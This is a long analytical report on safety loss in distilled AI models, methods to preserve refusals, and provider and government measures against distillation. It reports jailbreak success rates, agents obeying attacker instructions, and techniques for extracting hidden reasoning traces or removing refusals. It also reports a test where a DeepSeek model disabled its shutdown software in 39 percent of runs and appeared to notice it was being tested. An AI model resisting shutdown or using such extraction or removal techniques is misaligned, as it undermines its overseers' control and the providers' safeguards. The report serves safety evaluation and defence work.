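| Jailbreaks (810) | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |

The student did worse than its base on five of the six tests. The exception was jailbreaks, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the student was less safe in every test. The difference was clearest on the misuse of code tools, but the 4.8-point rise on cyberattacks is within sampling error.

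In every row, the student's rate moved from Llama's in the direction of R1's. This suggests that the student took on some of its teacher's behavior, including its slightly better resistance to jailbreaks. But without a control, training on reasoning problems in general could explain the changes for the worse just as well. R1 was also not a very safe teacher. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper on R1, rates its built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o from May 2024. Someone distilling Claude would start with a more cautious teacher.

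The same student did better in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues found that it refused 55.1 percent of risky questions, compared with 52.5 percent for Llama 3.3, and gave harmful answers to 3.5 percent, compared with 6.9 percent. It did worse on questions about discrimination, where refusals fell from 25.9 to 19.8 percent. The researchers suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and that R1's answers made up for this.

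The other five students are evidence about learning refusals rather than losing them. The student that handled 72 percent of harmful requests safely in the long-text test started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, so it probably learned much of its caution from R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* supports this, because it found that opening sentences that determined whether the small Llama student refused had similar effects in a Qwen student, which had the same teacher but a different base model. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B student's caution was shallow, though, and its safety rate fell from 72 to 34 percent on average when it had to piece a harmful request together from fragments.

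Several studies blur this distinction. Li and colleagues rank the R1 students among the three most vulnerable of 13 model families and write that the students consistently did worse than their base models. But the Llama 3.1 model they name is the Instruct version, and DeepSeek didn't start from that version. Kini and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time against chat models and 80 percent of the time against distilled reasoning models. That would be a huge loss if every student had started from the chat model in its pair, but comparing a student with an Instruct model doesn't show that it started from one.

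Distilled models can also be confused with their teachers when they share a name. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found that "DeepSeek-R1" responded unsafely to 12 percent of 1,260 test requests, compared with 1.2 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. They had actually tested the 70-billion-weight student distilled from R1. They didn't test R1 itself or the student's base model, so the result can't show how distillation affected safety.

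### DeepSeek's main models

The models at the center of the allegations are harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what DeepSeek trained them on. In the most prominent test, from September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it still responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on leading US models.

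CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the vendors' services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It could do this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. If CAISI tested those two through the providers' services, filters may have blocked some requests. A separate figure for gpt-oss would allow a fairer comparison with DeepSeek's models than the average for all the US models does.

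A gap of 86 points is too large to be sampling error, and filters are unlikely to explain all of it. It is good evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models had weaker safeguards than their US rivals, but not that copying weakened them. DeepSeek's own rating of R1 points to limited safety training, which could produce the gap with or without distillation. Publishing the weights doesn't change how an unmodified model answers, but running them directly left out the external filter that, according to Guo and colleagues, makes DeepSeek's own service much safer.

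Tests of successive versions also suggest that DeepSeek's own training choices matter. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from an evaluation project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.3% | 34.4% |
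| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning on | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 7.5% | 2.1% |

The test used 120 direct requests, 20 from each of six categories, so the differences among the DeepSeek models in that column are within sampling error. Their resistance to jailbreaks improved a lot between March and August 2025, and the US agencies say DeepSeek was distilling for at least part of that time. The 39.6 percent for R1-0528 is far below CAISI's 94 percent, which shows how much the result depends on the jailbreak used.

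Phi-4-reasoning-plus was the safest model in the table. Microsoft trained it on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed model, and included safety examples in the training data. Distilling a closed model evidently doesn't have to produce an unsafe copy if the developer also works on safety.

CAISI's later reports on Chinese models contain less about refusals. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption, and its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that US testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

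AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes the newest independent test of a DeepSeek model, in which Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 as an agent. The model did better than earlier V4 versions on tests involving blackmail and dangerous tools. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

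Resisting shutdown is a different failure from helping someone build a weapon, so these results bear only indirectly on Anthropic's claim. Distillation could have contributed if the training data rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, but so could DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Open weights can't explain the result, since Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service. The improvement over earlier versions again suggests the developer's safety work makes a difference.

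### Kimi K3 and the other accused developers

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the model US officials most directly describe as a copy of Claude. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested its hacking skills in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. It completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

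This is the closest any official test has come to testing Anthropic's claim, but it didn't compare safeguards. The two institutes gave no refusal rate for Kimi K3, and they tested the closed US models with external safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Switching those safeguards off would also help in a test of refusals, because testers could compare Claude's trained refusals with Kimi K3's without Claude's filters affecting the results.

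Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best US models. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a training set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. If so, the filters limited what Kimi K3 learned, even though it didn't inherit them. This would make distillation somewhat less dangerous than Anthropic suggests.

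The explanation is plausible but hard to test. Moonshot may simply have put little effort into offensive hacking. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored lower than Kimi K3, but it can't serve as an undistilled comparison because the US agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too. Moonshot may also never have trained Kimi K3 to refuse to carry out attacks, which would explain why it attempts them.

Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI warns that people can remove the safeguards of such models, so modified copies may refuse less often than the published version that testers examine. People can also remove the safeguards of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so this risk comes from publishing weights, whether or not the developer distilled someone else's model.

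Models from the other accused companies vary widely in safety. Li and colleagues found Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking to be one of the three safest of their 32 open models, while Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air did worse than Meta's older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both the Alibaba and Z.AI models came out in 2025, before the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, though the US agencies say that Chinese companies' distillation began in late 2024. If Alibaba did distill US models for Qwen3-Next, the result shows that a distilled model can still be comparatively safe, but otherwise it isn't evidence about the effects of distillation.

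The companies have published little that would help. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese developers, including all six that the US agencies accuse. Only 31 models had published safety results that matched that specific model, and nine of those had them by launch. The developers may have run other tests privately. They have the base models and training data that outsiders lack, so any of them could train a control and run the full comparison on its own models.

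## Keeping safeguards through distillation

A developer that distills lawfully, for example from its own larger model or from one whose license allows it, controls the student's base model, training data and loss, and can test the student before release. Experiments suggest that such a developer can keep most refusals with fairly little effort, although few of them tested students distilled from a different model.

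### The base model

The developer should start from a model that already has safety training, because the main repair methods bring out refusals that the student model has already learned. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) warns that its method may not work on a base model without such training, and *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit for its own method.

Safety-trained base models can react differently to the same data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained several models on 10,000 harmless reasoning traces from a distilled dataset. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, kept their reasoning ability but gave more harmful answers. A larger Qwen2.5 model, a Gemma model and a Ministral model didn't follow that pattern. Ministral's reasoning got much worse, but it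 didn't comply with harmful requests more often. A short trial run on each candidate base model is therefore worthwhile.

Another option is to strengthen the base model's safety before further training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small teacher model, SafeLM, whose training had included safety material from the start. A student wrote its own replies to safety prompts and learned from SafeLM's token probabilities. Later training on school mathematics raised the student's attack success rate by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for a model with ordinary safety training. The student didn't inherit SafeLM's weakness on general tests, scoring 48.2 percent to SafeLM's 27.4.

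### Harmful requests in the training data

Training on harmless reasoning data can lead a model to generate reasons for complying with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that reasoning models often recognized a request as harmful and then gave an excuse for answering it. When a user asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing defenses. The original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, while the reasoning models built on them complied with 60 to 95 percent.

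Yong and Bach then retrained a Qwen student on its original 1,000 science and mathematics examples plus some examples of reasoning about safety. With only 50 safety examples, the student refused over 95 percent of harmful requests and did as well as before on science and mathematics. In about 37 percent of its safe answers, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the student refused anyway. Both safety benchmarks contained only harmful requests, so they couldn't measure whether the student also refused harmless ones.

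The developer should therefore include harmful requests in the distillation data and exempt them from any correctness filter. It should also check how the teacher handles borderline requests, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that training on careful but engaged replies can weaken a small student model's refusals.

### The training format and the loss

Budathoki and colleagues found that student models trained with the chat template learned more but lost more refusals than those trained without it. The researchers trained only small adapters, so the loss of refusals may be larger or smaller when a developer adjusts all the weights.

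Changing the loss can protect refusals without adding safety examples to the training data. Zhu and colleagues penalize movement along a safety direction in the student's activations:

loss = cross-entropy + γ × average of d²

To find the direction, the researchers ran the original model on 520 harmful requests, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer, and averaged the difference in activations. In each layer of the network, d measures how far training has moved the activations along that direction. The penalty is γ, which the researchers set to 0.5, times the average of d² over the layers where training most affected how the model processes harmful requests. Squaring d prevents opposite shifts from canceling out. If there were two such layers, with d equal to 2 in one and −4 in the other, the penalty would be 0.5 × (4 + 16)/2 = 5.

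Training raised the 7-billion-weight student's rate of harmful answers from 13.3 to 25.3 percent without the penalty, but lowered it to 11.3 percent with the penalty. On GPQA, a difficult science test, the student scored 33.3 before training, 35.7 after ordinary training and 31.3 after training with the penalty. Zhu and colleagues report a 2-point drop relative to the original model. But a developer choosing a loss function should compare the two trained students, and the penalty lowered the score by 4.4 points, more than ordinary training had raised it. The penalty also made this student use extended reasoning less often, which partly defeats the purpose of training on reasoning traces. The main results don't cover needless refusals.

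### SafeSteer

After distillation, the developer can give the student further safety training. SafeSteer, from June 2026, needs only 100 harmful prompts and no stronger model. It works in four steps:

1. Make a safety teacher. The researchers compare a model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find its refusal direction. They add this direction to the activations of a copy of the model as it writes. The copy then refuses almost everything, and a Llama version even declined to say who Larry Page is.
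2. Find the vocabulary of refusal. The teacher answers the 160 harmless instructions eight times each. At each of the first five to seven tokens, a program lists the 200 tokens whose probability the added direction raised most in proportion. The 50 tokens that appear most often across these lists, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", become the safety tokens.
3. Let the student write. The student, another copy of the original model, answers the 100 harmful prompts eight times each.
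4. Correct the student on its own answers. At each position, the program compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the 50 safety tokens and adjusts the student's weights.

The student thus gets corrections at the points its own harmful answers reach, which a teacher that always refuses would never reach. The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence with every other token left out:

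loss = sum of q ln(q/p) over the 50 safety tokens

Here q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. Because the sum covers only 50 tokens, it can be lower when the two models disagree than when they agree. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, that token contributes −0.22 when the student's probability is 0.1, −0.33 at 0.33, and 0 at 0.9. Training therefore pushes the student toward about 0.33, which may help explain why it refuses less indiscriminately than its teacher. When the researchers rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, a Qwen2.5 student became even safer but lost 3 points of general ability.

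The table gives average attack success across seven safety benchmarks, average scores on five tests of general ability, and refusals among 805 harmless requests. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because two of the paper's printed averages are slightly wrong.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | General ability, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
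|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.6% → 1.6% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.8 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

SafeSteer clearly helped the Qwen models but hardly changed the larger Llama model. Needless refusals nearly doubled for both Qwen models, though from a low level. The harmless requests used in the test were ordinary ones, such as how to clean a showerhead, so harmless requests that sound dangerous might produce more refusals. General ability held up less well when the models sampled their answers at temperature 1, and the smaller Llama model's score fell from 60.1 to 55.6 in that setting.

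All four models were already fairly safe, so the experiment doesn't show that SafeSteer can repair a student that distillation has damaged. It may be able to, because Budathoki and colleagues found that the refusal direction still worked in two weakened students. But training on the wrong tokens can make a model less safe. When Li, An and colleagues used the original Llama 3 model instead of the safety teacher in the second step, they got mostly formatting tokens such as line breaks. Training on those raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 1 to 75 percent.

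### Other ways to restore refusals

ThinkSafe tests safety training directly on distilled students. Lee and colleagues added an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt and had the student generate its own reasoning and refusal. They also collected its normal answers to harmless prompts, discarded any responses that a safety classifier flagged, and trained the student on the rest with the instruction removed. The table compares training on this data with training on other safety data, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama student that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

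| Safety data | Attack success, HarmBench | Needless refusals, XSTest | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.3% | 0.4% | 67.7 |
| refusals with a fixed, minimal trace | 32.4% | 50.0% | 62.9 |
| R1's reasoning and answers (SafeChain) | 44.5% | 1.6% | 64.1 |
| 1,000 traces from a larger model, guided by safety policies (STAR-1) | 21.3% | 12.0% | 64.5 |
| the student's own refusals (ThinkSafe) | 27.1% | 1.6% | 67.6 |

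Training on refusals without real reasoning made the student refuse half of the harmless requests. STAR-1, the source of Yong and Bach's 50 examples, gave the lowest attack success rate but lowered reasoning scores by 3 points and added many needless refusals. ThinkSafe kept nearly all of the student's reasoning ability. It worked even better on a Qwen3 model of the same size, reducing attack success from 35.1 to 9.1 percent.

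Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, correct the student on its own answers, as SafeSteer does, but use an instruction to make the teacher safer. They give the teacher a different instruction for harmless prompts, to discourage needless refusals. They also found a low-compute way to choose the refusal instruction, by measuring before any training how often each candidate turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. In all three models they checked, instructions with a higher rate produced safer students. This kind of training is slow. On the smallest Qwen3 model, a version of it took Lee and colleagues 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took about 3 hours and achieved similar safety.

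A developer who still has the original base model can also use it as a teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repaired models that had learned a new skill from data containing 1,500 harmful examples. They trained each model to match the original's output probabilities on harmful prompts and its own pre-repair probabilities on task prompts. For a Llama 2 model that wrote database queries, the attack success rate fell from 62.1 to 2.4 percent, while accuracy rose from 61.1 to 62.6 percent.

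That repair used the same chat format as the harmful examples. After a repair in a plainer format, 28.3 percent of attacks in that format still succeeded, and the model's accuracy fell to 56.6 percent. The original model was also much less safe in the plain format, where 18.6 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.7 percent in the chat format. A developer who plans to publish the weights should therefore repair and test the student in more than one format.

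A safety method that works in one study may not work in another. SafePath trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short reminder about safety. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that SafePath cut attack success on StrongReject from 66.0 to 25.6 percent in the seven-billion-parameter R1 student. Lee and colleagues tested SafePath on the same student and benchmark and found a slight rise, from 63.6 to 64.9 percent.

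### Filters around the finished model

A filter on requests and replies can't reduce the student's skill, but it uses more computing power, slows replies, and sometimes blocks harmless work. DeepSeek says its filter makes its service much safer, but the experiments above tested students without a filter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a student complies with 10 percent of harmful requests and a filter catches 80 percent of those replies, so that 2 percent of harmful requests still get a harmful answer. If the filter also blocks 1 percent of harmless replies and only one request in 1,000 is harmful, then over a million requests it would stop 80 harmful answers and wrongly block about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer may accept that tradeoff for bioweapons but not for mild insults. The combined rate could also be worse than 2 percent, because a jailbreak that works on the student may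 also disguise its reply from the filter. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the student without the filter, and the relevant rate is 10 percent.

### Preservation targets

A student can lose privacy protections as well as refusals. Kini and colleagues found that reasoning training raised average scores on a mathematics benchmark from 49.8 to 70.8 percent. They also tested whether models would reveal personal data from a prompt that included examples of refusing to do so. Models trained on reasoning traces leaked the data 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent for ordinary chat models.

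Wang proposes that developers choose preservation targets, which are abilities outside the main benchmark that the student must keep for its intended use. For refusals, the target is the boundary between what the teacher refuses and what it answers, so the tests would cover requests on both sides. The loss on each ability is the average difference between teacher and student over the relevant test requests. For example, if a request scores 1 when only one of the models refuses it and 0 otherwise, disagreement on 12 of 100 requests gives a loss of 0.12.

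That number should be broken down, because a student gets the same score whether it newly answers 12 questions about nerve gas or 12 about killing a Python process, a routine computing task. Wang accepts that some differences from the teacher are improvements, such as fewer needless refusals. Developers would publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" listing the intended use, the targets, the losses they found or didn't measure, and why they accept them.

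Wang sets no universal thresholds, because a loss that is tolerable in a creative-writing assistant may be unacceptable in a medical one. This is sensible, but it lets a developer excuse almost any result afterward. Writing down numerical limits before training makes that harder.

### A release decision

All figures in this example are invented. A developer wants a programming assistant and sets three requirements before training. The student model must gain at least 8 points on a programming test, comply with at most 8 percent of harmful requests, and refuse at most 5 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

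| Model (invented figures) | Task gain | Attack success rate | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6% | 3% |
| Student trained on programming answers only | +14 | 19% | 2% |
| Student with bare refusals added | +12 | 4% | 17% |
| Student with safety reasoning added, then further safety training | +11 | 7% | 4% |

The programming-only student has the best task score but exceeds the limit on attack success. The student with bare refusals is the safest but refuses too many harmless requests. Only the student with safety reasoning meets all three limits, with 3 points less task gain.

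The student's 7 percent rate is close to the limit, though. With 1,000 test requests, the true rate could be as high as about 8.6 percent from sampling error alone. The developer should therefore delay the release and test more requests. If the rate is still 7 percent after 4,000 requests, the likely range for the true rate is about 6.2 to 7.8 percent, and the student passes.

The limits also depend on how serious the developer judges the harm to be. Suppose users send 100 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The student with bare refusals would give three fewer harmful answers than the one with safety reasoning, but it would needlessly refuse 260 more requests. For a general programming assistant, the developer might reasonably prefer the student with safety reasoning. If the three extra harmful answers could help someone build a weapon, the developer should tighten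 the limit on harmful answers or add a filter for that subject.

### Distillers who don't want safeguards

These methods work only if whoever trains the student uses them. When someone distills a model without permission, its provider doesn't choose the student's base model, training data or loss function, and can't make the distiller test the result. The distiller can delete every refusal from the teacher's answers before training.

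Distillation can also remove refusals that the student already has. In the experiment by Guo, Ma and colleagues, 1,500 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on the Llama 2 model from 1.7 to 62.1 percent, and the model still learned its new skill. SafeSteer makes a safety teacher by adding a refusal direction, which a developer could subtract just as easily. The sturdier refusals that Shang and colleagues transferred survived later training on harmless mathematics, which is a much weaker test than a deliberate attempt to remove them.

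A distiller who is merely indifferent to safety might use 50 safety examples or 100 harmful prompts if a customer demanded a safer model, because they cost very little compared with a large distillation campaign.

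## What providers and governments can do about copying

Providers can limit the outputs a distiller collects, but they can't make it add safety training. Governments can punish distillers for collecting outputs or restrict access to the chips that training requires. Most of these measures would make copies rarer or less capable, but few would make any copy safer.

### Account checks and shared warnings

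After its February allegations, Anthropic tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes distillers had most often used to open false accounts. It also built software to detect coordinated activity across many accounts.

Resellers can replace banned accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls defenses such as account bans triage, because new accounts appeared within hours and the labs behind the accounts suffered no consequences. Providers have since become faster at banning accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and closes whole networks at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). These counts don't show that bans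 work, because they would also rise if more distillers were trying.

A distiller that loses access to one provider can also turn to another. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Moonshot has started distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out. If the report is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses moved some of the copying to other providers.

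Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud companies and authorities. But competitors that agree on which customers to refuse risk breaking antitrust law. Sokhansanj proposes government guidance or a legal safe harbor for such cooperation. The guidance could build on an existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, though as of July Congress had extended that exemption only through September 30, 2026. Shared warnings don't help when a model's weights are public, because a distiller can run the model on its own computers.

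### Protected reasoning

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now concentrate on protecting reasoning traces. In a test by Anthropic, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the traces therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points. The share of the training benefit this removes depends on the student's score before training. If that score had been 60 percent, a figure invented for illustration, the summaries would still have provided more than half of the gain from full reasoning.

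*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a similar comparison that OpenAI ran on cybersecurity tasks. Student models trained on exact traces again did better than those trained on summaries. This is some evidence that protecting traces limits the spread of dangerous skills, although OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide them.

Showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't stop attackers from extracting the full version. A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning, so a protected record of it stays attached to the conversation. An attacker can edit the conversation and ask the model to repeat that reasoning. OpenAI's system now drops the earlier reasoning if a customer changes a message that came before it. Anthropic prevents accounts opened after August 31, 2026 from editing the conversation history of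 its newest large models. Both companies also use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to keep reasoning from leaking. Anthropic's classifier has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language, and OpenAI's checks the instructions that a model sends to outside software.

OpenAI tested its defenses with six AI models that tried to extract protected reasoning. On average, they succeeded in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). At the newer model's rate, 10,000 attempts would still yield about 20 reasoning traces. A real distiller can study the defense and invent new attacks, so its success rate may be higher than in the test.

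### Anthropic's estimate of 90 to 99 percent

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that the company's new methods had reduced the number of reasoning tokens harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company giving the equivalent range of "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

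If distillers used to extract 10 billion reasoning tokens, they would now get 1 billion at one end of that range and 100 million at the other, a tenfold difference. One billion tokens could still be a large training set.

The estimate also depends on how well Anthropic recognizes extraction, because it can only count what it detects. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of data and Anthropic detected all of it. If it now detects 5 units and misses another 10, it measures a 95 percent fall when the true fall is 85 percent. New defenses make this error more likely because they give distillers a reason to disguise their requests.

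A distiller that can no longer get Claude's reasoning can still collect its final answers and summaries, and the SWE-bench result suggests that these are valuable too. The 90 to 99 percent figure is good evidence that one valuable kind of data has become much harder to get from Claude, but it doesn't show that distillation of Claude has fallen by as much.

### What the defenses cost customers

The limits on editing a conversation forced some developers to change their software. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Since September 24, it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with error rates this low, so a customer can pay for a request that Anthropic refused by mistake. The charge makes it expensive for an attacker to keep trying until an extraction attempt succeeds.

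O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it is going wrong, and a customer who can't see it may not notice before the agent deletes something. Hiding reasoning therefore helps protect a model from being copied but makes it harder for customers to catch an agent's mistakes. A provider can reduce that risk if its own monitoring catches the same mistakes.

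Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens that distillers would have bought. It admits that the incentives favor doing nothing. A provider with less money or a smaller lead may well keep selling to distillers.

### Secretly weakened answers

A provider could give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The distillers would then pay for bad training data and might not notice until the model they trained on it performed poorly.

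In June, Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5 less effective for customers who used it to develop competing models, either by changing prompts or by adjusting the model itself, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Unlike these changes, its measures against distillation attempts were to remain visible to the user.

If a safeguard is triggered by mistake, a customer who gets a refusal can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets subtly worse code may put it into a product. Anthropic argued that invisible safeguards could be narrower and quicker to deploy, because users can't probe ones they don't know about. Willison records that by June 11 Anthropic had apologized and called the decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff".

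### Delayed Chinese models

On November 26, Reuters reported that the providers' defenses had slowed Chinese AI development. The story, which relies on anonymous sources, ran in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

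The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the same month. Chinese labs had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires suppliers to have an export license to send such chips to a foreign data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

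The new rule took effect only on November 19, so it probably doesn't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. The source said the rule could delay the release from the end of the year to early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That forecast is about lost computing, so it isn't evidence about defenses against distillation.

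The remaining evidence is one anonymous source and one late model. A model with roughly 3 trillion parameters can be delayed for many reasons, and the source called the safeguards only part of the explanation. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that week, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. The evidence suggests that the defenses caused some delay, but it doesn't show how much.

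Chip limits and defenses against distillation also reinforce each other. Anthropic pointed out in February that a distiller needs advanced chips to use what it extracts. If Chinese progress slows noticeably in 2027, it will be hard to say which measure was responsible.

### The White House memorandum and Congress

The White House memorandum of April 23 (NSTM-4) made foreign distillation a matter of national security. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the memorandum also treats existing computer-crime and trade secret law as inadequate against distillation on this scale. The White House accepts legitimate distillation, which Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, called a "vital part" of creating open models. A memorandum can direct federal agencies, several of which later issued the joint advisory, but it can't create a crime or give a provider a new right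 to sue.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would provide for sanctions against foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities, and for a public list of those companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April. It apparently had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends.

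Critics of the bill, whose arguments 何 summarizes, object that its definition of distillation relies too much on violations of a provider's terms of service. A provider can rewrite its terms, so it could change which conduct leads to federal sanctions. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That seems a better test, because it covers the conduct that makes the 2026 allegations serious and excludes a researcher who only breaches an ordinary contract.

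They also worry that the list of offenders could rest on what AI companies report, with no independent check. They want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each entry. The impossible dates in the joint advisory show why this would be useful.

In October, members of both parties proposed another, less ambitious bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with nonbinding recommendations to share threat information and impose costs on illicit extraction.

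### Sanctions and Chinese retaliation

The government can impose sanctions without a new law. Just Security proposes three steps, each of which the United States would take only if the previous one failed to change the labs' conduct:

1. Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, whose members can't receive controlled American goods, software or technology without a license. The government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company acts against US security or foreign policy interests.
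2. Declare a national emergency over the taking of American AI capabilities. The president could then bar US cloud companies from supplying the labs with computing power for training, and freeze the assets of resellers and of individuals who ran the campaigns.
3. Freeze the labs' own assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign cloud companies that kept serving the labs could face sanctions too.

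The US government has already put one of the companies accused of distillation on the Entity List. It listed Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. If defenses against distillation did delay GLM-5.5, Z.AI was still distilling American models in 2026. Hansen's appeal in mid-November for Entity List sanctions suggests that the government had not yet listed the other accused labs.

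This is only a partial test, because the government didn't list Z.AI for distillation and never offered to delist it if it stopped distilling. A company that has already lost access to American goods has little left to lose by distilling. Just Security's plan is meant to avoid this problem with a promise to ease the pressure on labs that verifiably end their campaigns and dismantle their networks of false accounts.

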